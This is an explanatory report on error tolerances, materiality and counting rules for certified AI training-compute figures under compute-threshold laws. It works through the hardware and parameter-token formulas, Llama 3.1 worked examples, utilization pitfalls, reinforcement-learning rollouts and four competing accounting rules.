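# Error tolerances and materiality in certified AI training-compute figures

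## Why a certified compute figure needs a margin of error

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP here always means a count of operations. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, has a confusingly similar abbreviation.) The largest models take more than 10^25 operations to train, or ten trillion trillion.

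Some AI laws now impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), called a compute limit, and several proposals for international agreements would impose prohibitions above such a limit. To determine whether a model exceeds the limit, its developer estimates the training compute, and this estimate is the declared figure. If a company officer had to certify the declared figure and could be prosecuted if it were false, the rules would have to specify how much error is allowed, because every such figure is wrong by some amount.

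### Why laws count operations

Regulators mostly care about what a model can do, but they can only test that once the model exists, and a compute figure is available sooner. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using compute. First, compute tracks capability. Second, developers can estimate it before training and know it before release. Third, outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Fourth, it tracks cost, so the duties fall on well-funded developers.

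The evidence for the first reason comes from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the size of a training run and how well the model predicts text. In a chart of 231 language models reproduced by Erben and colleagues, larger runs clearly tend to produce better predictions. The link is weaker for any particular skill, and it has been weakening overall. Developers now put more effort into post-training, the stages after the main run that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and these can add a lot of ability for little compute. Algorithms are also improving. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so the models that reach a fixed compute limit become more capable over time.

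Small errors in such a rough proxy probably don't matter for judging danger. There is no good reason to think a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP is riskier than one slightly below. But a small error near the limit can change the legal consequences, because they depend on the number and change abruptly there.

### The limits and where they stand

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status, early December 2026 |
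|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Example agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^22 | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring | Proposal |
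| The same agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposal |

The EU limit was still 10^25 after one round of amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act's wording as of 27 July 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect that day and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can change the limit by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because, they argued, the present limit covers too many older models that likely pose no systemic risk, but the Commission appears not to have done so.

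Enforcement has changed more than the number has. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

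In the United States, the limits are set by state law. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) cover models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law firm Davis Polk describes this limit as identical to California's. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have until 1 January 2027 to register with New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that both the New York and California laws could still conflict with federal efforts to restrict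 state regulation of AI.

A newer New York bill would make compute figures matter more. The "RAISE Act 2.0", which two legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, would let a state office limit the compute developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and would require state-licensed outside examiners, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Current law imposes duties on a developer that crosses 10^26 operations, whereas under the bill a developer could be using more compute than the state allows.

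The lowest numbers in the table come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI sets the ban well below today's frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It also proposes a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal to train under the agreement, though people could keep using models that predate it.

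No government has adopted MIRI's text, and talks on any global pact are at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from November that the EU is renewing its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. It is unclear whether such a pact would include a compute limit.

### An estimate, not a meter reading

AI developers have no standard way to measure training compute directly. They calculate it either from how many chips ran and for how long, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed.

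A compute figure can depend heavily on utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That implies about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, which is roughly the H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Real training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent utilization in the same format, the 16 chips would need five years. An inspector who knew only that the chips had run for two years could not tell whether the total was 10^24 or 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

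Erben and colleagues found no standard method for calculating training compute that works across different kinds of model and training. The European Commission had not asked for technical standards on general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

Some figures are also forecasts. Under the EU Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the limit. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this before the main training run begins. New York's definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. A figure from that stage can turn out wrong because the plan changed.

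### Errors of counting and errors of measurement

Two honest developers can report different totals for the same model because they disagree about which operations to count. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about 20 per cent of its compute budget. Suppose another model has the same split, with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the main run and 2.1 × 10^24 in post-training. A developer who counts only the main run will declare 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU limit. One who counts everything will declare 1.06 × 10^25, which is above it. Even if both measure perfectly, their figures will differ because they have no shared counting rule that says which operations belong in the declared figure. Better instruments or record-keeping would not fix this.

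Measurement error is the difference between the declared figure and the true count under a fixed counting rule. It can be random or systematic.

Random error makes some readings too high and others too low. Suppose a training run uses 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP a day for 100 days, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If each day's reading is typically off by 10 per cent and the daily errors are independent, most of the errors cancel. The percentage error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so it is typically about 1 per cent. The developer's figure will almost always fall between 1.03 and 1.07 × 10^25, correctly above the EU limit.

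Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. Suppose the developer of that same run has no daily readings and assumes a utilization of 40 per cent, when the chips in fact ran at 44. Each day's figure is then 9 per cent too low, and so is the total of 9.5 × 10^24, which falls under the limit even though the model is over it. A longer run would not reduce the percentage error, because every day's figure is too low by the same proportion.

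For a compute limit, systematic error is a bigger worry than random error because it does not average out. It can come from a single assumption that looks reasonable, and a developer who wants to stay under the limit has a motive to choose an assumption that lowers the figure.

### What an officer's signature would add

Officer certification comes from company law. A named person, often the chief executive or the head of finance, signs a statement that a report is accurate, and may face prosecution if they knew it was false. Top executives of companies listed in the United States have signed financial reports this way since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The signature gives someone inside the company a personal reason to check figures that outsiders can't easily check.

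No AI agreement in force requires an officer to certify training compute in this way. New York requires a registration statement, but the items listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* are names, addresses, owners and contact people. The statement needs no compute figure or officer's signature, and failing to correct false information carries a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The state office can ask for more information on its form, so it could request a compute figure without a new law. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use.

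If certificates were introduced, they would need a tolerance, meaning an amount of measurement error that the rule accepts without treating the figure as wrong. Without one, an officer who certified 9.5 × 10^24 operations would almost certainly be signing a statement that is literally untrue. Careful officers would refuse to sign, or would add so many qualifications that the certificate committed them to nothing. Careless or dishonest officers could excuse their errors by pointing out that everyone's figure is off. The drawback of a tolerance is that a developer who knows its size can plan a run that uses all of it. The EU already accepts a 30 per cent margin, in guidelines that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page acknowledges are not legally binding.

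A tolerance only sets how far the declared figure may be from the true one. The figure from the developer who declared 9.5 × 10^24 when the truth was 1.05 × 10^25 is wrong under a 5 per cent tolerance but acceptable under a 10 per cent one, even though the model was over the limit.

Whether an error of a given size matters depends on how close the model's compute is to a threshold. A 9 per cent error on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would not change its status under either the EU Act or MIRI's agreement, since its compute is less than half the EU limit and about four times the level at which MIRI's agreement bans training. For the model at 1.05 × 10^25, an understatement of the same size would hide the fact that it exceeds the EU limit.

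Whether an error in a certified figure is a crime depends on what the signing officer knew. An officer who relied in good faith on an engineer's estimate of 40 per cent utilization has made a mistake, perhaps a serious one. If the engineers had measured 44 per cent and told the officer before the signing, the same declared figure could be grounds for prosecution.

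## How training compute is calculated and how far the methods disagree

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the 30 per cent margin and give formulas for the two methods of calculating training compute, from the chips and from the model. For a large language model with good records, the two methods agree to within about 25 per cent. For small models and for reinforcement learning, the results can differ by a factor of several, usually because the assumed utilization was higher than the chips achieved.

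### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilization. N times L is the total chip time, which developers usually report in GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training.) NVIDIA puts the peak of its H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. In an hour at full speed, one H100 would perform 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 operations, or about 3.6 × 10^18. At 40 per cent utilization it performs 1.4 × 10^18. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

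The first three inputs are fairly easy. Developers track chip-hours because they cost a lot of money, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilization is harder, because the developer needs to know how much work the chips did, which is nearly the thing it set out to calculate. Engineers usually work it out from the speed of the run:

U = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (N × H)

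Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes into training the model. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that MFU is calculated from the model's design and its observed speed in tokens (words or parts of words) per second, not read from a counter on the chip. It leaves out operations that the chips repeat to save memory, which the Commission's guidelines also exclude. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs in its methods guide, *Estimation*.

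### Counting from the model

The second formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, derives the 6 as follows.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, the step that produces a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number for each token and adds the product to a running total. The forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

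In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It does two calculations for each layer, and each takes about as much arithmetic as that layer's forward pass. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs for the calculations on the layer before. Together they take 4 operations per parameter, which brings the total to 6 when added to the 2 from the forward pass. Changing the parameters also takes arithmetic, but the computer does that only once for a large batch of tokens, so it hardly affects the total.

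A model with a billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

### What the six leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones. Its cost grows with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model has in view at once. Over both passes, the derivation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies an extra cost per token of

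6 × layers × context length × width

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a standard design, the extra cost as a share of 6 × P is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the width. The paper drops this term because the models it covers are mostly much wider than a twelfth of their context length.

The Commission's guidelines misstate this condition. According to their footnote, attention is negligible if the number of *parameters* is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Any modern language model passes that test, so a developer who relied on the footnote would never find a reason to add attention back in. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a billion tokens, where attention would take far more compute than everything else.

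Engineers also disagree about the size of the attention term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a coefficient of 12 where the older derivation uses 6. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which on average make up half the context, but the version with 12 counts the whole context. If the software skips the unused half, the version with 6 is closer to what the chips computed; otherwise, the version with 12 is closer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the larger version and counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, which is 20 per cent more than 6 × P.

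A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from the embedding table, a list that converts tokens into numbers. Its parameters need no arithmetic because the chip only looks up an entry. In that 8-billion-parameter model, the table holds about 6.5 per cent of the parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the attention and vocabulary terms both shrink relative to the rest as models grow, so the simple formula is most accurate for the largest models, as long as the context stays short.

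A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so P must be the number of *active* parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters and activates 40 billion for each token, a developer who enters the total will get a figure ten times too high. The Commission states its formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines P as the total. The measuring tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the active count, or the total if the active count is missing.

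Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model, so that training leaves its parameters unchanged. Erben and colleagues count 4 operations for a frozen parameter instead of 6. But the frozen part needs only the forward pass if no trainable layer comes before it, so the right number is then 2.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta published the inputs for both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure.

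For the hardware formula, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta reports utilization of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384 chips, and 38 per cent in a later stage with long contexts. At those rates, the total is between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
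|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Same, plus attention to half the context | 4.07 × 10^25 |
| Same, plus attention to the whole context | 4.35 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 38 to 43 per cent utilization | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Same, less 10 per cent downtime | 3.8 to 4.2 × 10^25 |

Attention accounts for part of the gap. The model is 16,384 numbers wide and trained mostly with a context of 8,192 tokens, so attention to half the context adds only about 4 per cent to the compute. But for roughly the last 800 billion tokens, Meta lengthened the context in six stages to 131,072 tokens, and at that length attention adds 67 per cent. The two attention rows in the table are calculated as if all 800 billion tokens ran at the full length, which overstates the compute somewhat. Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents,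 which lowers the actual compute further. NVIDIA's count for this model, 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, comes to 4.1 × 10^25 over the whole run, with no allowance for the longer contexts.

Downtime probably explains most of the remaining difference between the two methods. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and says the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. The reported utilization seems to cover only the time the chips were working. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, the developer has to reduce either the hours or the utilization by up to a tenth, and the two methods' results then overlap.

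This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Put the formula for U into the hardware formula, and N and H cancel:

C = L × tokens per second × operations per token

Time multiplied by tokens per second is the number of tokens, so the hardware method becomes the same calculation as the model method. If Meta's engineers had miscounted the operations per token, the error would appear in both results. Comparing the results still checks that the hours, token count and reported speed are consistent, which would catch a missing month of training or a wrong number of chips.

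Outsiders often know the hours but have to guess the utilization, and the smaller Llama 3.1 models show how large the resulting error can be. Meta lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the version with 70 billion parameters. At 41 per cent utilization, as in the main stage of the larger model's training, that gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU limit. With about 15 trillion tokens, the simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, well under the limit. The two figures agree only if utilization was about 25 per cent. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the same comparison implies about 14 per cent. Some of the listed hours may have been spent outside the main run, but one model's utilization can't safely be applied to another, even within the same family.

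### How far apart the methods usually come out

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers disclosed enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, plus or minus 0.68. If 0.68 is a standard deviation, a factor of 2 between a model's two estimates is not unusual. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit). But R² can be high even when many pairs disagree by half or more, if the models span several orders of magnitude, as models in compute databases generally do.

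The study also says that the two methods differ by a factor of 2 at most. This claim comes from Epoch AI's 2022 article *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which is less definite. An appendix compares the methods on "a few models", which are now old, and finds that they differ by no more than a factor of 1.7. A footnote says the estimates "tend to be" within a factor of 2. The study's 23-model comparison also uses Epoch AI's data, and two of its four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the 2022 article, so the comparison and the factor-of-2 claim should not be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

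These comparisons probably overstate the error a developer would make with its own records, since the analysts had only published information. But they may understate it for the models that matter now, because developers who publish everything tend to have simple training runs, and the comparisons provide little evidence about models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

In Epoch AI's database, the best confidence grade, "confident", means a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. That is good enough for tracking trends over many years, but far too loose for deciding whether a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP has crossed 10^25.

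### Why a utilization figure needs a definition

Two engineers can correctly report different utilizations for the same run, for example because they measure different periods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for main training once the run was steady, and 18 per cent averaged over all training steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Applying the 21 per cent figure to all the hours would overstate total compute by about 17 per cent. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent, a normal figure for Llama 3.1, would get more than double the correct total.

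The methods also disagree because they count different operations as work. *Innata-0* (2026) reports 25.28 per cent for training a video model, or 31.04 per cent after including a frozen component that had to run during each update. For both figures, the developers calculated the operations for one small batch on one chip and scaled up, rather than measuring the whole job directly.

Utilization figures may also be based on different peaks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion operations per second on H100s. That is 56 per cent of the theoretical peak, but 70 per cent of the 794.5 trillion that engineers consider achievable in practice. Multiplying the theoretical peak by 70 per cent would therefore overstate total compute by a quarter. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 per cent. Most of the uncertainty in a utilization figure comes from choices such as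 which peak to use, which affect every day of training in the same way.

### An error budget

An error budget lists the uncertainty in each input and combines them. When a formula multiplies its inputs, and the errors are small and unrelated to one another, the percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a developer knows the number of chips to within 1 per cent, the running time to within 2 per cent and the utilization to within 10 per cent:

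√(1² + 2² + 10²) = √105 ≈ 10.2 per cent

Nearly all of the total error comes from utilization. Perfect records of chips and time would reduce it only to 10 per cent, whereas halving the utilization error would reduce it to 5.5 per cent. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the developer made every doubtful choice in its own favour, they add up to about 13 per cent.

Only the random part of these errors shrinks over a long run. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because the chips slowed in the midday heat, but that hardly affects a total over months. If the utilization figure includes the wrong operations, that error persists for the whole run.

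The model method has fewer sources of error. A developer knows its parameter count exactly and should know its token count to within about 1 per cent. If it counts the operations per token, including attention, to within 3 per cent, the combined error is √(1² + 3²), or 3.2 per cent. The model method should therefore be more accurate for an ordinary training run when the developer has all the inputs. Epoch AI also prefers it, because utilization is hard to estimate.

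Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. These are good reasons for an inspector to prefer it, but they don't make its estimates more accurate.

### Mistakes that double or halve the figure

An error budget doesn't cover cases where someone uses the wrong convention. These mistakes are often much larger than any measurement error:

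| Mistake | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| Taking the chip's "sparse" peak speed instead of its "dense" one | Doubles it |
| Using the H100's 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run | Doubles it |
| Counting a multiplication and addition as one operation | Halves it |
| Counting the forward pass only | Cuts it to a third |
| Entering total instead of active parameters | Multiplies it by total ÷ active |
| Entering the size of the whole cluster instead of the chips in use | For Llama 3.1 405B, raises it by half |

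The sparse peak applies when half the parameters in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them. Training doesn't normally meet this condition, but manufacturers often advertise the higher number. The datasheet that Epoch AI reproduces for an older NVIDIA chip marks the difference only with an asterisk.

The multiplication mistake arises because chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Manufacturers count this as two operations when they state peak speeds, but some software tools count it as one. Epoch AI found that such tools were generally unreliable for training because most gave wrong answers when the backward pass was included.

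An error in the chip's peak speed, H, doesn't change the compute total if the developer uses the same wrong value throughout. The hardware formula multiplies by H, and utilization is calculated by dividing by H, so doubling H halves the utilization and leaves the total the same. The total will be wrong if the two figures assume different peaks, which can happen when the engineering team supplies the utilization and the legal department takes the peak speed from a datasheet. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the work done in a fast 4-bit format by the chip's slower 16-bit peak, so its "utilization" can exceed 100 per cent. That figure can still be used to calculate compute, but only with the 16-bit peak.

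These errors are easy to spot, because if two estimates differ by almost exactly a factor of 2, someone has probably mixed up a convention.

### The puzzle of Model H

The Commission's guidelines appear to contain a tenfold error. They treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings it under the EU's basic duties for such models. To justify the number, an annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models, A to H, with roughly a billion parameters each. The largest estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for Model H. The annex calculates this from the 370,000 H100-hours listed in the model card, assuming 50 per cent utilization.

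The description fits Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, whose model card lists 370,000 hours on the same chip, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12, or 6.6 × 10^22, about a tenth of the Commission's figure. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists 5.4 × 10^22 because it rounds the parameter count to 1 billion.

For the two methods to agree, utilization would have to be about 5 per cent. That is low but not absurd, given that the same comparison suggests 14 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The hours might also cover more than the main run. Meta made the small model by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training the result to imitate the outputs of that model and of Llama 3.1 70B. However, the card lists the time spent producing those outputs separately, so that time shouldn't account for the gap. Attention couldn't plausibly add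 nine times the original compute estimate at ordinary context lengths. The Commission's 50 per cent utilization figure was most likely far too high, though only Meta's records could settle the question.

The choice of method determines whether Model H exceeds the legal threshold of 10^23. Its compute is more than six times the threshold when calculated from chip-hours, but below it when calculated by the model method. Switching from chip-hours to the model method also moves Model H from the largest of the eight examples to the smallest.

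Erben and colleagues suggest two ways to handle such disagreements, but neither works well for Model H. The first is to treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, and Model H's gap is just under that. The second is to use the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a type of average that stays closer to the smaller one. For Model H it gives 1.2 × 10^23, which is slightly over the threshold, but there is little reason to believe that number. If one estimate rests on a bad assumption, the average includes the error too. It would be better to find the assumption and replace it with a measurement.

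### Reinforcement learning

The standard formulas fit the main training run best, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates many answers, called rollouts, and a grader scores them. The developer then updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A single utilization figure describes this stage poorly because generating answers and updating the model use the chips very differently.

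During ordinary training, a chip can process thousands of tokens of existing text at once. In a rollout, the model writes each answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports at most about 10 per cent utilization for generation on an H100, after considerable optimization. Those were audio models outside reinforcement learning, so the figure is only a rough guide to rollouts.

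Generation also takes most of the time. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers were capped at 16,000 tokens. The share passed 95 per cent when the cap was 32,000 tokens or more. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 70 to 80 per cent for typical jobs.

Many chips also sit idle while they wait for the few answers that take much longer than the rest. On one workload in that paper, waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of all GPU time. The more recent *TIDE* (2026) puts the loss from idle and inefficient chips at 17 to 40 per cent of the GPU-hours in each step, depending on the task, the hardware and how the developer divides the work.

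The utilization that training software reports may cover only a small part of the training computation. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the figure from VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning framework, covers only the updates, not the rollouts or the "reference" pass that compares the new model with an earlier version. *ThunderSync* (2026) includes the time spent waiting for rollouts in its figure but leaves out the operations and the chips that produced them.

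Suppose a developer spends a million H100-hours on reinforcement learning, with four-fifths of the time going to rollouts at 8 per cent utilization and one-fifth to updates at 40 per cent. The average utilization is 14.4 per cent, and the total is 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer applies the 40 per cent figure for updates to all the hours, it gets 1.4 × 10^24, nearly three times the correct total. If it counts only the updates, because the software reports only those, it gets 2.8 × 10^23, which is 44 per cent too low.

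Counting operations avoids much of this problem. The model needs about 2 operations per active parameter for each token it generates, another 2 if there is a reference pass, and 6 for the update. A token that goes through all three stages takes about 10 operations per parameter, so counting only the usual 6 would miss 40 per cent of the work, assuming the counting rule includes rollouts. Attention needs its own term, since the answers can be very long. The developer also has to log every generated token during training, including those in answers it discards, because the count can't be reconstructed from the finished model and a bill for GPU-hours.

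## Which operations count, and how the answer moves the total

A developer that has logged every operation, including rollouts, still has to decide which ones to count in the declared figure. Published counting rules differ so much that the same project can be below a compute limit under one rule and at almost twice the limit under another.

Four documents explain in some detail which operations count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a 2024 brief from an industry group of large AI developers. The European Commission gives its rule in an annex to the July 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues propose another in their report. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) has the broadest rule. Only the Commission's rule is backed by a regulator, which bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

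The disputed items include synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produced, and distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" that is usually larger. They also include the second calculation of activations, which are intermediate results that the chips sometimes calculate twice to save memory, and abandoned branches, which are experimental versions of a model that the developer threw away.

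| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts (implied) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | No mention | Count under the general test | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | No mention | Counts | Excluded if reusable | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | No mention | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
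| Discarded samples | No mention | Count if the data is private | Excluded | Count |
| Training the teacher | No mention | Excluded | Excluded | Counts, unless the teacher was openly available |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Excluded | No mention | Count |
| Abandoned branches | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Count |
| Merged models | All parts count if the developer trains them further together | All parts count | Depends on how the developer combines them | All parts count, unless openly available |
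| Number precision | All formats equal | All formats equal | All formats equal | No mention |
| Safety-only work | No mention | Testing excluded, training counts | No exemption | Excluded |

The Forum's column has many gaps because its brief lists seven principles and gives no general test for operations they don't cover. The Commission does have a general test, which is to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Erben and colleagues count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Casper and colleagues count all compute the developer uses on the project before the final system exists, apart from the exemptions in the table.

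### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model, uses it to write synthetic text, and keeps that text private. The developer then pre-trains a student on that text and other data, fine-tunes it with reinforcement learning, and abandons a few branches in the process. The limit is the EU's 10^25 FLOP, or 10 in this table's units.

| Activity, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
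|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning with rollouts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Recomputed activations | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| Abandoned branches | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **8.5** | **9.7** | **18.5** |

All four totals depend on how one reads the rule. The brief doesn't mention rollouts, synthetic data or teachers, so the Forum's 8.5 rests on the assumption that rollouts are part of training and the other two are not. If a developer counted the updates but not the rollouts or reference passes, and every token went through all three stages, the 1.5 would fall to 0.9 and the total to 7.9.

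The 8.5 under Erben and colleagues' rule is even less certain. Erben and colleagues don't discuss recomputed activations. Leaving them out seems the better reading, because the report builds on the Forum's guidance and its formula of 6 operations per parameter per token doesn't include them. But recomputed activations feed directly into parameter updates, so someone who applied the test literally would get 10.3, which is over the limit. Under the report, developers can also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of the total. Fine-tuning is 17.6 per cent of 8.5, so a developer might argue for declaring only 7.0.

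The Commission's 9.7 applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which marks a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". That would exclude the synthetic data and perhaps the rollouts. The guidelines call both the broader and the narrower count "training compute".

Casper and colleagues get a total of 18.5 by assuming that the developer trained the teacher model itself and did none of the work purely for safety. If the teacher were another company's open model, the total would be 12.5.

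### Rollouts and synthetic data

A rule that leaves out rollouts, such as self-play games, can miss nearly all the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the total. They count the self-play because the games depended on how well the system played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

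Language models are less extreme, but rollouts matter more than they used to. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

The treatment of discarded rollouts is less clear. Erben and colleagues allow developers to leave out operations whose outputs never feed into an update, which could include these rollouts. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, which suggests that discarded rollouts should count too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because finding the 10 required generating the rest. In the invented project, if the teacher wrote ten samples for each one the developer kept, counting only the kept ones would cut the 1.2 to 0.12 and the total to 8.6.

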